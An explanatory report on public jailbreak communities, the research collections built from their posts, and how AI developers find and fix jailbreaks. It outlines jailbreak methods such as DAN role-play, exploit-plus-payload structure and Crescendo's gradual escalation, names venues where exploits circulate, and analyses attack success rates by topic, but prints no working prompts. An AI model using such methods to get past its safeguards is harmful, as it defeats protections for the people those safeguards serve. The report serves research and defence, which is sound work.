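# Public jailbreak communities and prompt collections as a source of information for AI developers

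## What is a jailbreak, and where do people post them?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a weapon. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have looked for wordings that get around these refusals, and many have posted what they found on Reddit, Discord, X, GitHub and websites for trading prompts. Developers can read most of these sites too.

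*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which gathered jailbreak posts into a collection called JailbreakHub, defines a jailbreak prompt as one written to bypass a safeguard and draw out harmful content that the developer's usage policy forbids. So a model that gives a harmful answer to a plain question has a weak safeguard but has not been jailbroken. Researchers call a jailbreak "in-the-wild" when ordinary users, rather than a laboratory, wrote and shared it.

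### Exploit and payload

A jailbreak prompt usually has two parts. Suppose a food company runs a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the recipe for the company's tomato soup. A customer who asks outright gets a refusal. A jailbreak prompt would have this shape:

[a page of text meant to make the model set its rules aside] + [what is in the tomato soup?]

A jailbreak combines an exploit, the reusable text that defeats the safeguard, with a payload, the forbidden request. People mostly post exploits, and readers add their own payloads. (*Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow*, a guide from the security company Pillar Security, instead uses "payload" for the text that the communities share.) A developer who blocks only one payload leaves the exploit usable with others. If a soup company blocks questions about soup, for example, the same exploit will still get the recipe for the bread.

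A universal jailbreak is a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few. Breadth is a matter of degree, because developers do not guard every subject equally well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable, but that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. An exploit that its author advertises as universal may therefore have produced nothing worse than rude jokes and a drug recipe, and may fail on subjects the developer guards more heavily.

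It can be hard to say whether a narrow jailbreak is a jailbreak at all. The one that led to an export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 amounted, according to the account Willison (2026) relays, to a request to fix some code.

### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything that stops harmful use, and developers use several kinds together. Where a developer can fix a weakness depends on which safeguard the jailbreak gets past.

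Safety training is the layer inside the model. It usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly, including refusals. Fixing this layer requires training the model again and releasing a new version.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests or answers, and block those they classify as harmful. A developer can replace a classifier without changing the model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), at McGill University, found that Meta's assistant blocks harmful requests before the model can respond, a blunt but effective method. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, OpenAI is developing a classifier that monitors the model's internal signals while the model writes and can interrupt the answer.

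The remaining layers act afterwards. Staff or software review the logs of past conversations for patterns that no single request reveals, and the developer bans the accounts responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such ban, on a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. A ban responds to what the account holder did, whether or not they used a jailbreak, and any exploit they used still works for everyone else.

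A post that claims to "jailbreak ChatGPT" is therefore vague. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found ChatGPT's app safer than its API, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model. But the app and the API served different models, so the researchers could not tell whether the app's extra layers or its model made the difference. Open-weight models are a simpler case because anyone can download and run them without the classifiers, and the developer has no logs to read or accounts to close. According to Davies, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

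### Three rates

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak is used. If the model answers 30 of 100 forbidden requests, the ASR is 30%. This rate should be compared with a baseline, because if the model answers 25 of the 100 without a jailbreak, the jailbreak has made little difference. Reports should also state what the rate is a share of. Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%, a result that Kumari cites, but that test used 10,000 different jailbreak prompts rather than one jailbreak on many requests.

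Two further rates describe a detector such as a safety classifier. The false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, so a detector that misses 5 of 100 attacks has a rate of 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, so a detector that flags 2 of 1,000 has a rate of 0.2%. A stricter setting lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. Even a small false positive rate is a problem for a popular product, since 0.2% of a million harmless requests is 2,000 wrongful refusals.

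### Where people post

Reddit is divided into forums on particular subjects, called subreddits. The best known for jailbreaks was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which was dedicated to sharing them. On the far larger r/ChatGPT, users could tag posts "Jailbreak". Shen and colleagues found that users often posted prompts in a standard format, such as a table, and that other users replied with feedback. This made Reddit convenient for developers, who could search it and see whether an exploit had worked for anyone besides its author.

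Discord is a chat platform divided into servers, which people enter through an invite link. Some servers have a channel just for prompts. Pillar Security lists a server called BASI first, and its members frequently share new material. BASI's founder goes by Pliny the Liberator and is probably the most prominent person in the field. A developer has to join a server like this to read it.

Prompt-sharing websites work more like catalogues. JailbreakChat held only jailbreaks, and visitors voted on how well each one worked on ChatGPT. FlowGPT and the browser extension AIPRM offer mainly ordinary prompts, for writing advertisements or practising English, with some jailbreaks among them. GitHub, where programmers publish code, also serves as an archive. The standard example is Pliny's L1B3RT4S, a public repository that sorts jailbreak prompts by the company whose models they target. He announces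 new ones on X.

4chan, an anonymous message board, and Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, attract rougher users. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, described 4chan users who made chatbots that acted out harmful stereotypes of the groups they hated. Much of the traffic on Telegram is commercial. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* recorded offers of jailbreaks for recent Claude models on one channel in 2026. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in a single month, against about 10,000 on Reddit, but that count covers AI services generally and is a poor measure of jailbreak activity.

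Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms, published a study in 2026 of how jailbreakers use different platforms. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram. The study's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, adds that they use X for promotion, with posts that link to Discord, but he calls this "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". The scheme is plausible and fits what others report about Discord and Telegram. However, it comes from research on cybercrime, and as IT Brew describes it, it leaves out Reddit, GitHub and the prompt websites, where hobbyists were easiest to find.

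Much of what people post in any of these places is poor. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes the early material as noisy, unverified and often useless. Bitsight, like ZeroFox and Flashpoint, sells threat monitoring and so has a reason to find threats, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

### From "Do Anything Now" to late 2026

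The first famous jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a family of prompts from the winter of 2022–23 that asked ChatGPT to play an AI without rules. Users copied the prompts, altered them when they stopped working and posted the new versions. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak gathered 12,800 members in its first six months, while the website JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. Shen and colleagues found that, starting in September 2023, prompt websites overtook Reddit and Discord as the main source of new jailbreaks.

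Jailbreak methods also changed. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, in which a user starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps towards the forbidden one. Because this kind of jailbreak is a way of conducting a conversation, people can explain it in a post but can't share it as a single block of text to paste. According to Stevens, between July 2025 and July 2026 users were moving from fixed prompts to disguised wording and to routing requests between models.

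Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest public venue, on 18 December 2025. The subreddit had more than 229,000 users, and Reddit gave no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. The ban notice cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, but did not explain how the forum had interfered. Reddit does not appear to have reversed the ban, and guides that still recommend the subreddit are out of date. In the same week, Pliny pointed out that X's new terms of service, in force from 15 January 2026, forbade jailbreaking and allowed X to close the accounts of people who did it. PiunikaWeb also mentions that GitHub removed repositories and suggests that the platforms coordinated, but its only evidence for coordination is the timing.

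Former Reddit users moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single owner who could ban them. People evidently kept using X too, since Aliapoulios still described it in 2026 as a gateway to the places where jailbreaking work continues. But developers lost a large forum that they could search without joining anything.

By June 2026, new models drew attention from sellers as well as hobbyists. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, and ZeroFox soon found discussion of alleged jailbreaks for them on criminal forums. Some customers may no longer want a jailbreak. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security firm Sophos had discovered a subscription service offering a model with no safeguards.

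### Who posts, and why

The fullest evidence on motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, at the very beginning of this history. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees, nearly all men, included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. The activity had no settled name yet, and interviewees called it "alchemy" and "spellcasting" as well as "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering".

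Most of them jailbroke models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Several said they were curious about what the model would do and lost an hour or two to trial and error. Others were worried about the technology, including one who wanted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to stop believing he had it under control and thought public failures would convince him. A smaller number already tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so.

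Only some of these motives explain why people publish their attacks as well as make them. For publishing, Inie and colleagues point to social credit. One interviewee had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the post. Another, a former improviser, considered the audience's replies part of the play. People also developed prompts by sharing them, posting their own variations on each other's work and taking care to give credit. Even professional testers built their first toolkits from what they saw on Twitter. People who wanted to tell the developer privately often had no channel for doing so. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, this is still a problem, so some public posts may be reports that people had no way to make privately.

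The interviewees all said they meant no harm. That is probably true, but the study could hardly have found otherwise. It recruited people who posted openly, acknowledges that nobody was likely to confess to a crime, and includes the absence of malice in its definition of the activity. The ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, writes about a different population, extremists who jailbreak models to produce material for recruiting followers and targeting minorities.

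A later survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), included people who weren't enthusiasts, though it asked about jailbreaking and not about posting. Of its roughly 900 respondents, 14.2% had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its limits, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get specific information, with some giving more than one reason. Hardly any of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were jailbreaking to get specific information, and someone who only wants an answer has less reason to write up how they got it.

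## What have researchers found by collecting publicly posted jailbreaks?

In 2023, several groups of researchers copied jailbreaks from the sites where people posted them, sorted them and tried them on the main chatbots. The largest of these early collections is JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues gathered from posts made between December 2022 and December 2023. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used 78 jailbreaks from a single website, and *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 448 from several places. The success rates in all three studies are out of date because they describe GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from 2023, but later researchers still use the collections to build and test detectors.

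### How JailbreakHub gathered its prompts

Shen and colleagues drew on 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two datasets already published by others. They chose the subreddits by counting posts that mentioned ChatGPT. For Discord, they searched a public directory for servers matching the word "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 with the most members and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. This method could not find servers that were not listed in the directory.

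Most forum posts are news, questions or complaints, so the researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by how users had labeled their own posts. They took posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas" from r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a forum for prompts in general, and prompts tagged "jailbreak" from FlowGPT. They counted every prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat, which existed only for jailbreaks. A script then extracted the prompts from the Reddit posts, and two of the researchers reviewed the results.

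The team searched 163,549 posts on r/ChatGPT and found only 176 jailbreaks. Across all 14 sources, it collected 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. Of these, 509 came from websites (including 405 from FlowGPT), 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and 2 from the two existing datasets. The FlowGPT jailbreaks, at least, were mostly aimed at one model. The site requires users to name the model a prompt is meant for, and they named GPT-3.5 for about 90% of its jailbreaks and GPT-4 for less than 3%.

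The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Jailbreaks grew longer over the year and were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. Most were similar in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts. This makes them harder to detect, because a prompt asking the model to play an AI without rules is similar to one asking it to play a pirate.

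### Grouping the prompts

Users copied and altered each other's prompts, so the 1,405 prompts contain far fewer distinct ideas. To group the near-copies, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. ("Soup" and "soap" have a distance of 1.) They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked every pair that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups with many links within them and few between them.

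The study calls the resulting 131 groups "communities", but "prompt clusters" is clearer because they consist of texts, not people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites the study as having identified "131 jailbreak communities over platforms such as Reddit and Discord", which a reader would naturally take to mean groups of people.

The number 131 depends partly on how the researchers grouped the prompts. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since three others gave between 127 and 140 clusters. The threshold of 0.5 could matter more, but the researchers do not report how many clusters other thresholds would produce. The method also compares wording, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words can end up in different clusters, which means 131 is not a count of the ways to jailbreak a model.

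About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers concentrated on the other 11 and named each one. The "Basic" cluster contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster combine several tricks and are about twice as long. "Opposite" prompts call for two answers, one from the model as usual and one from a character who contradicts it. "Toxic" prompts require the model to swear in every sentence, evidently because some authors wanted a rude chatbot rather than one that would answer anything. In the tests described below, an automated scale rated more than 22% of the answers to "Toxic" prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% of the answers to "Basic" ones.

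In the two smaller studies, researchers read the prompts and agreed on how to group them by method, and each study ended up with ten patterns. Most of the jailbreaks people posted in 2023 involved some kind of pretending. Liu and colleagues found this in 76 of their 78 prompts, which did things like give the model a role or describe the request as an experiment. In Yu and colleagues' collection of 448 prompts, 218 asked the model to simulate a different AI and another 141 used some other kind of role-play, for a total of 80%.

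### Who posted them

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from at least 803 user accounts. This count excludes the accounts behind the 79 prompts from JailbreakChat, which did not supply account names. Of the 803 accounts, 632 (78.7%) posted only one jailbreak. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people posting were amateurs and that their prompts did not necessarily work.

Twenty-eight accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, so 3.5% of the accounts posted nearly a fifth of the collection. The most productive account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner also discussed strategy with other users and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. These figures count accounts, and one person may have had several. Someone who posted once may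 have been passing on another person's prompt.

Yu and colleagues asked 92 people with varying knowledge of jailbreaking to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants succeeded. The small number of persistent posters therefore doesn't mean that few people were capable of writing them. The researchers also built a system in which an AI assistant repeatedly reworded a prompt and checked the result. Of 766 prompts that had previously failed, the system got 729 to produce harmful content.

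### How the jailbreaks were tested

To test how well the posted jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues took 13 topics from OpenAI's usage policy, including fraud, malware, hate speech and legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 forbidden questions on each topic, and the researchers checked them. They then chose five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined every prompt with every question and asked each combination five times, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

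13 topics × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 clusters × 5 prompts = 107,250

The researchers paired each of 55 jailbreaks with each of 390 questions and tested every pair five times. They ran the full set on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and three smaller open models, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak to get a baseline.

An attack counted as a success only if the model answered the question. If someone asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what a botnet is, the attack had failed. There were too many answers to read, so the researchers used ChatGLM to classify them. They also labeled 400 answers by hand and found that ChatGLM's labels matched theirs about 90% of the time. The failures it counted as successes and the successes it counted as failures nearly cancelled out, so averages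 over thousands of answers are more reliable than single labels, but a difference of two or three percentage points means little. ChatGLM was also one of the six models tested, so it classified its own answers.

On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 68.5%, compared with 41.0% when the researchers used no jailbreak. The most effective prompt reached 99.8%. Of the 55 prompts, 37 had an ASR above 80%, including 15 above 95%, and the remaining 18 pulled the average down. The jailbreaks also worked on models they weren't written for, and five exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

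### Why the average misleads

The increase from 41.0% to 68.5% looks moderate. It combines topics on which jailbreaks had an enormous effect with topics on which they had hardly any. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

| Topic | ASR with no jailbreak | Average ASR with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% |
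| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% |

Political lobbying had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any topic, at 85.5% across the six models, and Shen and colleagues call it the most vulnerable. But GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of these questions even without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy forbade the mass production of campaign material, but the model had evidently not learned to refuse it. Many of the "forbidden" questions were also fairly innocent. One legal-advice question asks how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax. A high ASR on such topics is therefore almost no evidence of how well a jailbreak works.

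The jailbreaks made GPT-3.5 less likely to answer requests about political lobbying. The researchers read some of the refusals and found that badly designed prompts were the main cause. In one case, the prompt had the model play a character for erotic role-play, and the model declined to write campaign emails because that wasn't the character's purpose.

GPT-3.5 refused most plain questions about fraud, illegal activity, malware, physical harm, hate speech and privacy, and the average jailbreak raised the share it answered from 9% to 60%. It answered most plain questions about economic harm, pornography, lobbying and legal, financial and health advice, and jailbreaks raised that share only from 74% to 77%. On the remaining topic, government decision-making, the share rose from 35% to 71%. The first six topics are the better test of what a jailbreak can do, since there were more refusals to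 overcome, and the increase there was about twice the average for all 13 topics.

The overall average is even more misleading for PaLM 2, because it makes the model look almost immune to jailbreaks. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 52.8% to 55.5% because larger changes in individual categories largely offset each other. The share of questions about illegal activity that it answered rose from 12.7% to 49.3%, while the share for pornography fell from 69.3% to 44.6%.

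Liu and colleagues also tested requests without a jailbreak as a control. GPT-4 answered all 25 plain attempts to get help with political campaigning and all 1,950 that used a jailbreak. For fraud, it answered none of the 25 plain attempts but 1,491 of the 1,950 (76%) that used a jailbreak.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies tested similar jailbreaks on models with the same names, and their success rates are far apart.

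| | Liu and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | JailbreakChat | 11 large clusters from JailbreakHub | FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, GitHub, Reddit, Discord |
| Prompts | 78 | 55 | 448 |
| Forbidden questions | 40 | 390 | 161 |
| Judge | The researchers | ChatGLM | Six trained annotators |
| What counted as success | An answer that broke OpenAI's policy | A real answer to the question | Anything except a refusal |
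| Success rate | GPT-3.5: 87%; GPT-4: 75% | GPT-3.5: 68.5%; GPT-4: 68.5% | 20% to 29%, depending on the method, over three models |

Liu and colleagues give 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but according to their own counts that is the rate for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's is 74.6%. Both rates should also exclude political campaigning and government decision-making, because neither model refused anything on those topics. Without them, the rates are 83% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for GPT-4.

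The low figure from Yu and colleagues is harder to explain. They used the most generous definition of success, counting any answer that wasn't a refusal, even a useless one, and they had removed prompts that forum users had voted down. Shen and colleagues got higher rates testing the most popular clusters, but popularity accounts for very little of the gap, since the 129 prompts they also tested from smaller clusters on GPT-3.5 averaged 64.4%.

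Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap between the studies' results. Explicit content was the hardest subject in Yu and colleagues' tests, with success rates between 4% and 16%. In JailbreakHub, GPT-3.5 answered 77% of the pornography questions with no jailbreak at all, which suggests that those questions were much milder. The model version could also explain some of the gap. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 during 2023, and most of the JailbreakHub prompts stopped working on the November version. An ASR therefore applies to a particular combination of prompt, question, judge and model version, and quoting it as a property of the jailbreak alone is misleading.

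The studies also differ on how many jailbreaks are universal. Yu and colleagues found that four of 448 prompts, less than 1%, succeeded more than half the time on average across all their questions and three models, even though obvious failures had already been removed from the collection. Shen and colleagues found five prompts with an attack success rate above 95% on two models. That is a much larger share, but their test was much smaller.

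Longer jailbreak prompts probably work slightly better, though two studies reached different conclusions. Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts worked better, with a weak positive correlation of 0.26. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 on the same measure and reported no significant link, but they had only 55 prompts, too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance.

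Comparisons between methods are less reliable. Liu and colleagues rank asking the model to simulate being jailbroken as the most effective pattern, with a 93.5% success rate, but only two prompts used it, based on the number of attempts they report. Yu and colleagues had more prompts for most methods and found small differences. Prompts that combine several methods did best, succeeding 29% of the time, while the worst category succeeded 20% of the time.

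Two prompts from the same family can perform very differently. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, which its author released nine days later, succeeded in all 200. The researchers think OpenAI had begun to block the older versions. But when Yu and colleagues changed only the name of the AI character in a highly effective prompt, it worked about as well as before. A developer therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a new version of a known jailbreak is more effective than the old one.

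### How good are the labels?

These findings assume that the prompts labelled as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues knew that users might tag posts wrongly, so they had three people label a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that they shared an idea of what a jailbreak is, but it doesn't show whether the users' tags were accurate, because the researchers do not report how often the three labellers agreed with those tags.

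In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) went back to the collection to build a dataset for training detectors, and called the collection's labels "inaccurate". They began with 3,219 supposed jailbreaks from JailbreakHub and had 2,674 left after removing duplicates. They then discarded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content, and sorted the rest partly with keyword searches and partly by hand. They found only 866 universal jailbreaks ready for a payload and another 72 with a payload already attached. Together, these made up about 35% of the prompts left after removing duplicates.

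This does not mean that 65% of the labels in JailbreakHub are wrong. Piet and colleagues started with more than twice as many prompts as the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues report, and they do not explain the difference. They also wanted only exploits that work with any payload, so they threw out prompts such as a story that gets a model to write forbidden erotica and nothing else. Such a story still fits Shen and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that the collection was not designed for training detectors.

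Some of what they removed would not count as a jailbreak under any definition, including harmful questions with no jailbreak around them, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. They do not say how many of each they found. They also rejected JailbreakHub's non-jailbreak prompts, which came from forums full of role-play and world-building and did not resemble what most people type into a chatbot.

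*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) still uses JailbreakHub's original labels, which divide the collection into 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, and adds 78 prompts from Liu and colleagues. A detector trained on erotic stories labelled as jailbreaks may learn to flag erotic stories. Its false positive rate could then look acceptable on more data from the same forums but be much higher among ordinary users.

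### Newer collections

Recent collections are far larger, but size is a poor guide to how many new jailbreaks people are posting. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prompt security, came with JailbreakDB, a dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, over 300 times as many as JailbreakHub, drawn from 48 sources. Its compilers merged datasets that earlier researchers had released rather than searching forums. Some of the sources are methods for generating attacks automatically, so the total reflects researchers' output more than what ordinary users post.

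The WildJailbreak dataset mixes collected and synthetic material. According to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), its makers used software to search real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics and found about 5,700 clusters of them. The software then combined these tactics into new prompts, so most of the adversarial prompts in the dataset were never posted by anyone. The dataset has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, including harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which developers can use to train a model not to refuse too often.

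A third approach is to study people's conversations with chatbots instead of forum posts. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six public datasets into 2.2 million conversations. Most came from ordinary users, and some came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON where people tried to break chatbots. The advantage over forum posts is that conversation logs show what people actually sent to a model, including things they would never have bothered to post.

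Creo and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They measured vocabulary, readability, predictability and several other features in a sample of about 104,000 conversations. Successful jailbreaks were slightly longer, but most other differences were negligible. They conclude that ordinary users' attacks are already as sophisticated as they can get, and that developers may be able to stay ahead of them.

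That conclusion, which would be good news for developers, depends on an odd definition of a successful jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted any conversation in which software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. This includes conversations where a user swears at a chatbot and it swears back, but probably misses those where a user politely tricks it into writing malware. By this definition, they found 36,288 successful jailbreaks, or 1.6% of the total.

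Piet and colleagues' work suggests how far off this may be. They gave messages from WildChat, one of the six datasets, to a small open model and read the 1,200 or so that drew a toxic answer. Only 54 were jailbreaks. Their definition was strict and the model was not the one the users had been talking to, so the true share could well be higher. Still, if most toxic exchanges involve no jailbreak, Creo and colleagues were largely comparing polite conversations with rude ones, and it isn't surprising that the two were about equally complex.

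## How do developers learn of new jailbreaks from the people who post them?

Research collections are usually months old when they are published, so a developer that wants to fix a jailbreak quickly has to learn of it another way. It can have its staff read the posts, pay another company to read them, invite private reports, or hire the people who write jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described learning from public posts. For Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the evidence is indirect. Someone at these companies probably reads the posts, but this is an inference from the fact that they are free to read and that Pliny's repository sorts them by the company whose models they target.

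### Staff who read the posts

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with four OpenAI staff, is the most direct account and dates from ChatGPT's first months. John Schulman, a cofounder, recalled checking Twitter a lot in the days after the launch, when screenshots of ChatGPT filled his feed. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that in the following weeks the team assessed the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Many of them were jailbreaks. According to Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, some had gone viral on Twitter, while other people chose to "reach out quietly". OpenAI added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data.

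The staff already knew that jailbreaking was possible. Before the launch, they and several outside groups had tried to break the model. Agarwal said the team had not completely missed the posted jailbreaks, because users had to use such convoluted methods to make them work. Leike thought it was very hard to predict what would happen once the public had the system, and said OpenAI therefore put a lot of emphasis on watching how people used it.

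They describe an informal process. A jailbreak that thousands of people had shared would reach the team, but one with a few votes on a subreddit might not, even if it worked better. None of the four mentioned a permanent routine for searching forums, and OpenAI's practice may have changed a lot since.

Public attention may also have affected whether OpenAI replied to reports. A tester named Kumar told Tech Monitor that he emailed the company about the workarounds he had found and heard nothing until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, his technique still worked, but the output was somewhat less vicious, which he took as a sign that OpenAI's teams had been working hard. One person's experience can't show how OpenAI treated reports in general, and the company may have read his email without answering it. Still, his story would have suggested to other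 testers that posting was the better way to get a reply.

Anthropic has responded to at least one public post. Soon after the company released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny posted what he said was a way around the model's safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content. Somebody at Anthropic must have looked into the claim to say that. But Pliny is well known, so a company can notice his posts without searching for anyone else's.

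### Paying others to watch

Developers can also learn of jailbreaks from threat intelligence vendors, which are companies that monitor public and criminal sites for clients. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop people getting help with biological weapons. As part of these safeguards, vendors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, particularly universal ones that would help with such weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that they also look for leaked API keys. Some customers, such as life science companies, have permission to use the models without the classifiers, so someone who stole one of their keys could avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak.

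In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described several of these arrangements differently:

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where vendors look | Public forums, black markets and other sources | The "deep and dark web" |
| Highest bounty for a universal jailbreak | $26,000 | $45,000 |
| Software that reviews past conversations | One way to find jailbreaks in use | Given less priority |

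The change in the first row may be only a change of wording. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that the vendors look for "publicly available" universal jailbreaks, and it would be strange to search hidden sites for these and skip the open ones. Taken literally, though, the newer description leaves out the places where hobbyists were easiest to find. The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only with special software. The deep web is everything that search engines do not index, which would include most Discord servers but not an open subreddit.

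The third row matters more because a developer that finds fewer jailbreaks in its own logs depends more on outsiders to tell it about them. In 2025, Anthropic expected that software reviewing stored conversations would help it identify jailbreaks in use. Nine months later it wrote that the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize", though it still listed the method among Fable 5's safeguards in July 2026. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, so the February arrangements may have changed again.

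Vendors search for a narrow range of jailbreaks. Anthropic is looking for universal jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons, and most of what people post does not fit that description. An exploit that makes Claude swear or write erotica would not count, even if it became popular.

A ZeroFox report from June 2026 is an example of what such vendors produce. Besides the offers on Telegram, it records an announcement that a Russian-speaking user made on the dark web on 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5. This is fast, and it shows a developer where to look. But ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged", and an advertisement is poor evidence that the product works, so the developer would still have to obtain the prompt and try it. Mozilla's 0din instead pays outsiders for jailbreaks, so it can give clients the technique itself.

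### How Anthropic's safety case relies on people who post

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes jailbreakers in its argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The argument starts from how long it takes to build a biological weapon. Anthropic expects someone without expertise would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that kept working for that long. There are three main ways to get one.

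Someone looking for a jailbreak could find one online, which Anthropic considers the most likely route. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "publicly known" if an internet search for a term like "jailbreak" readily turns it up. Anthropic can find such a jailbreak the same way and fix it.

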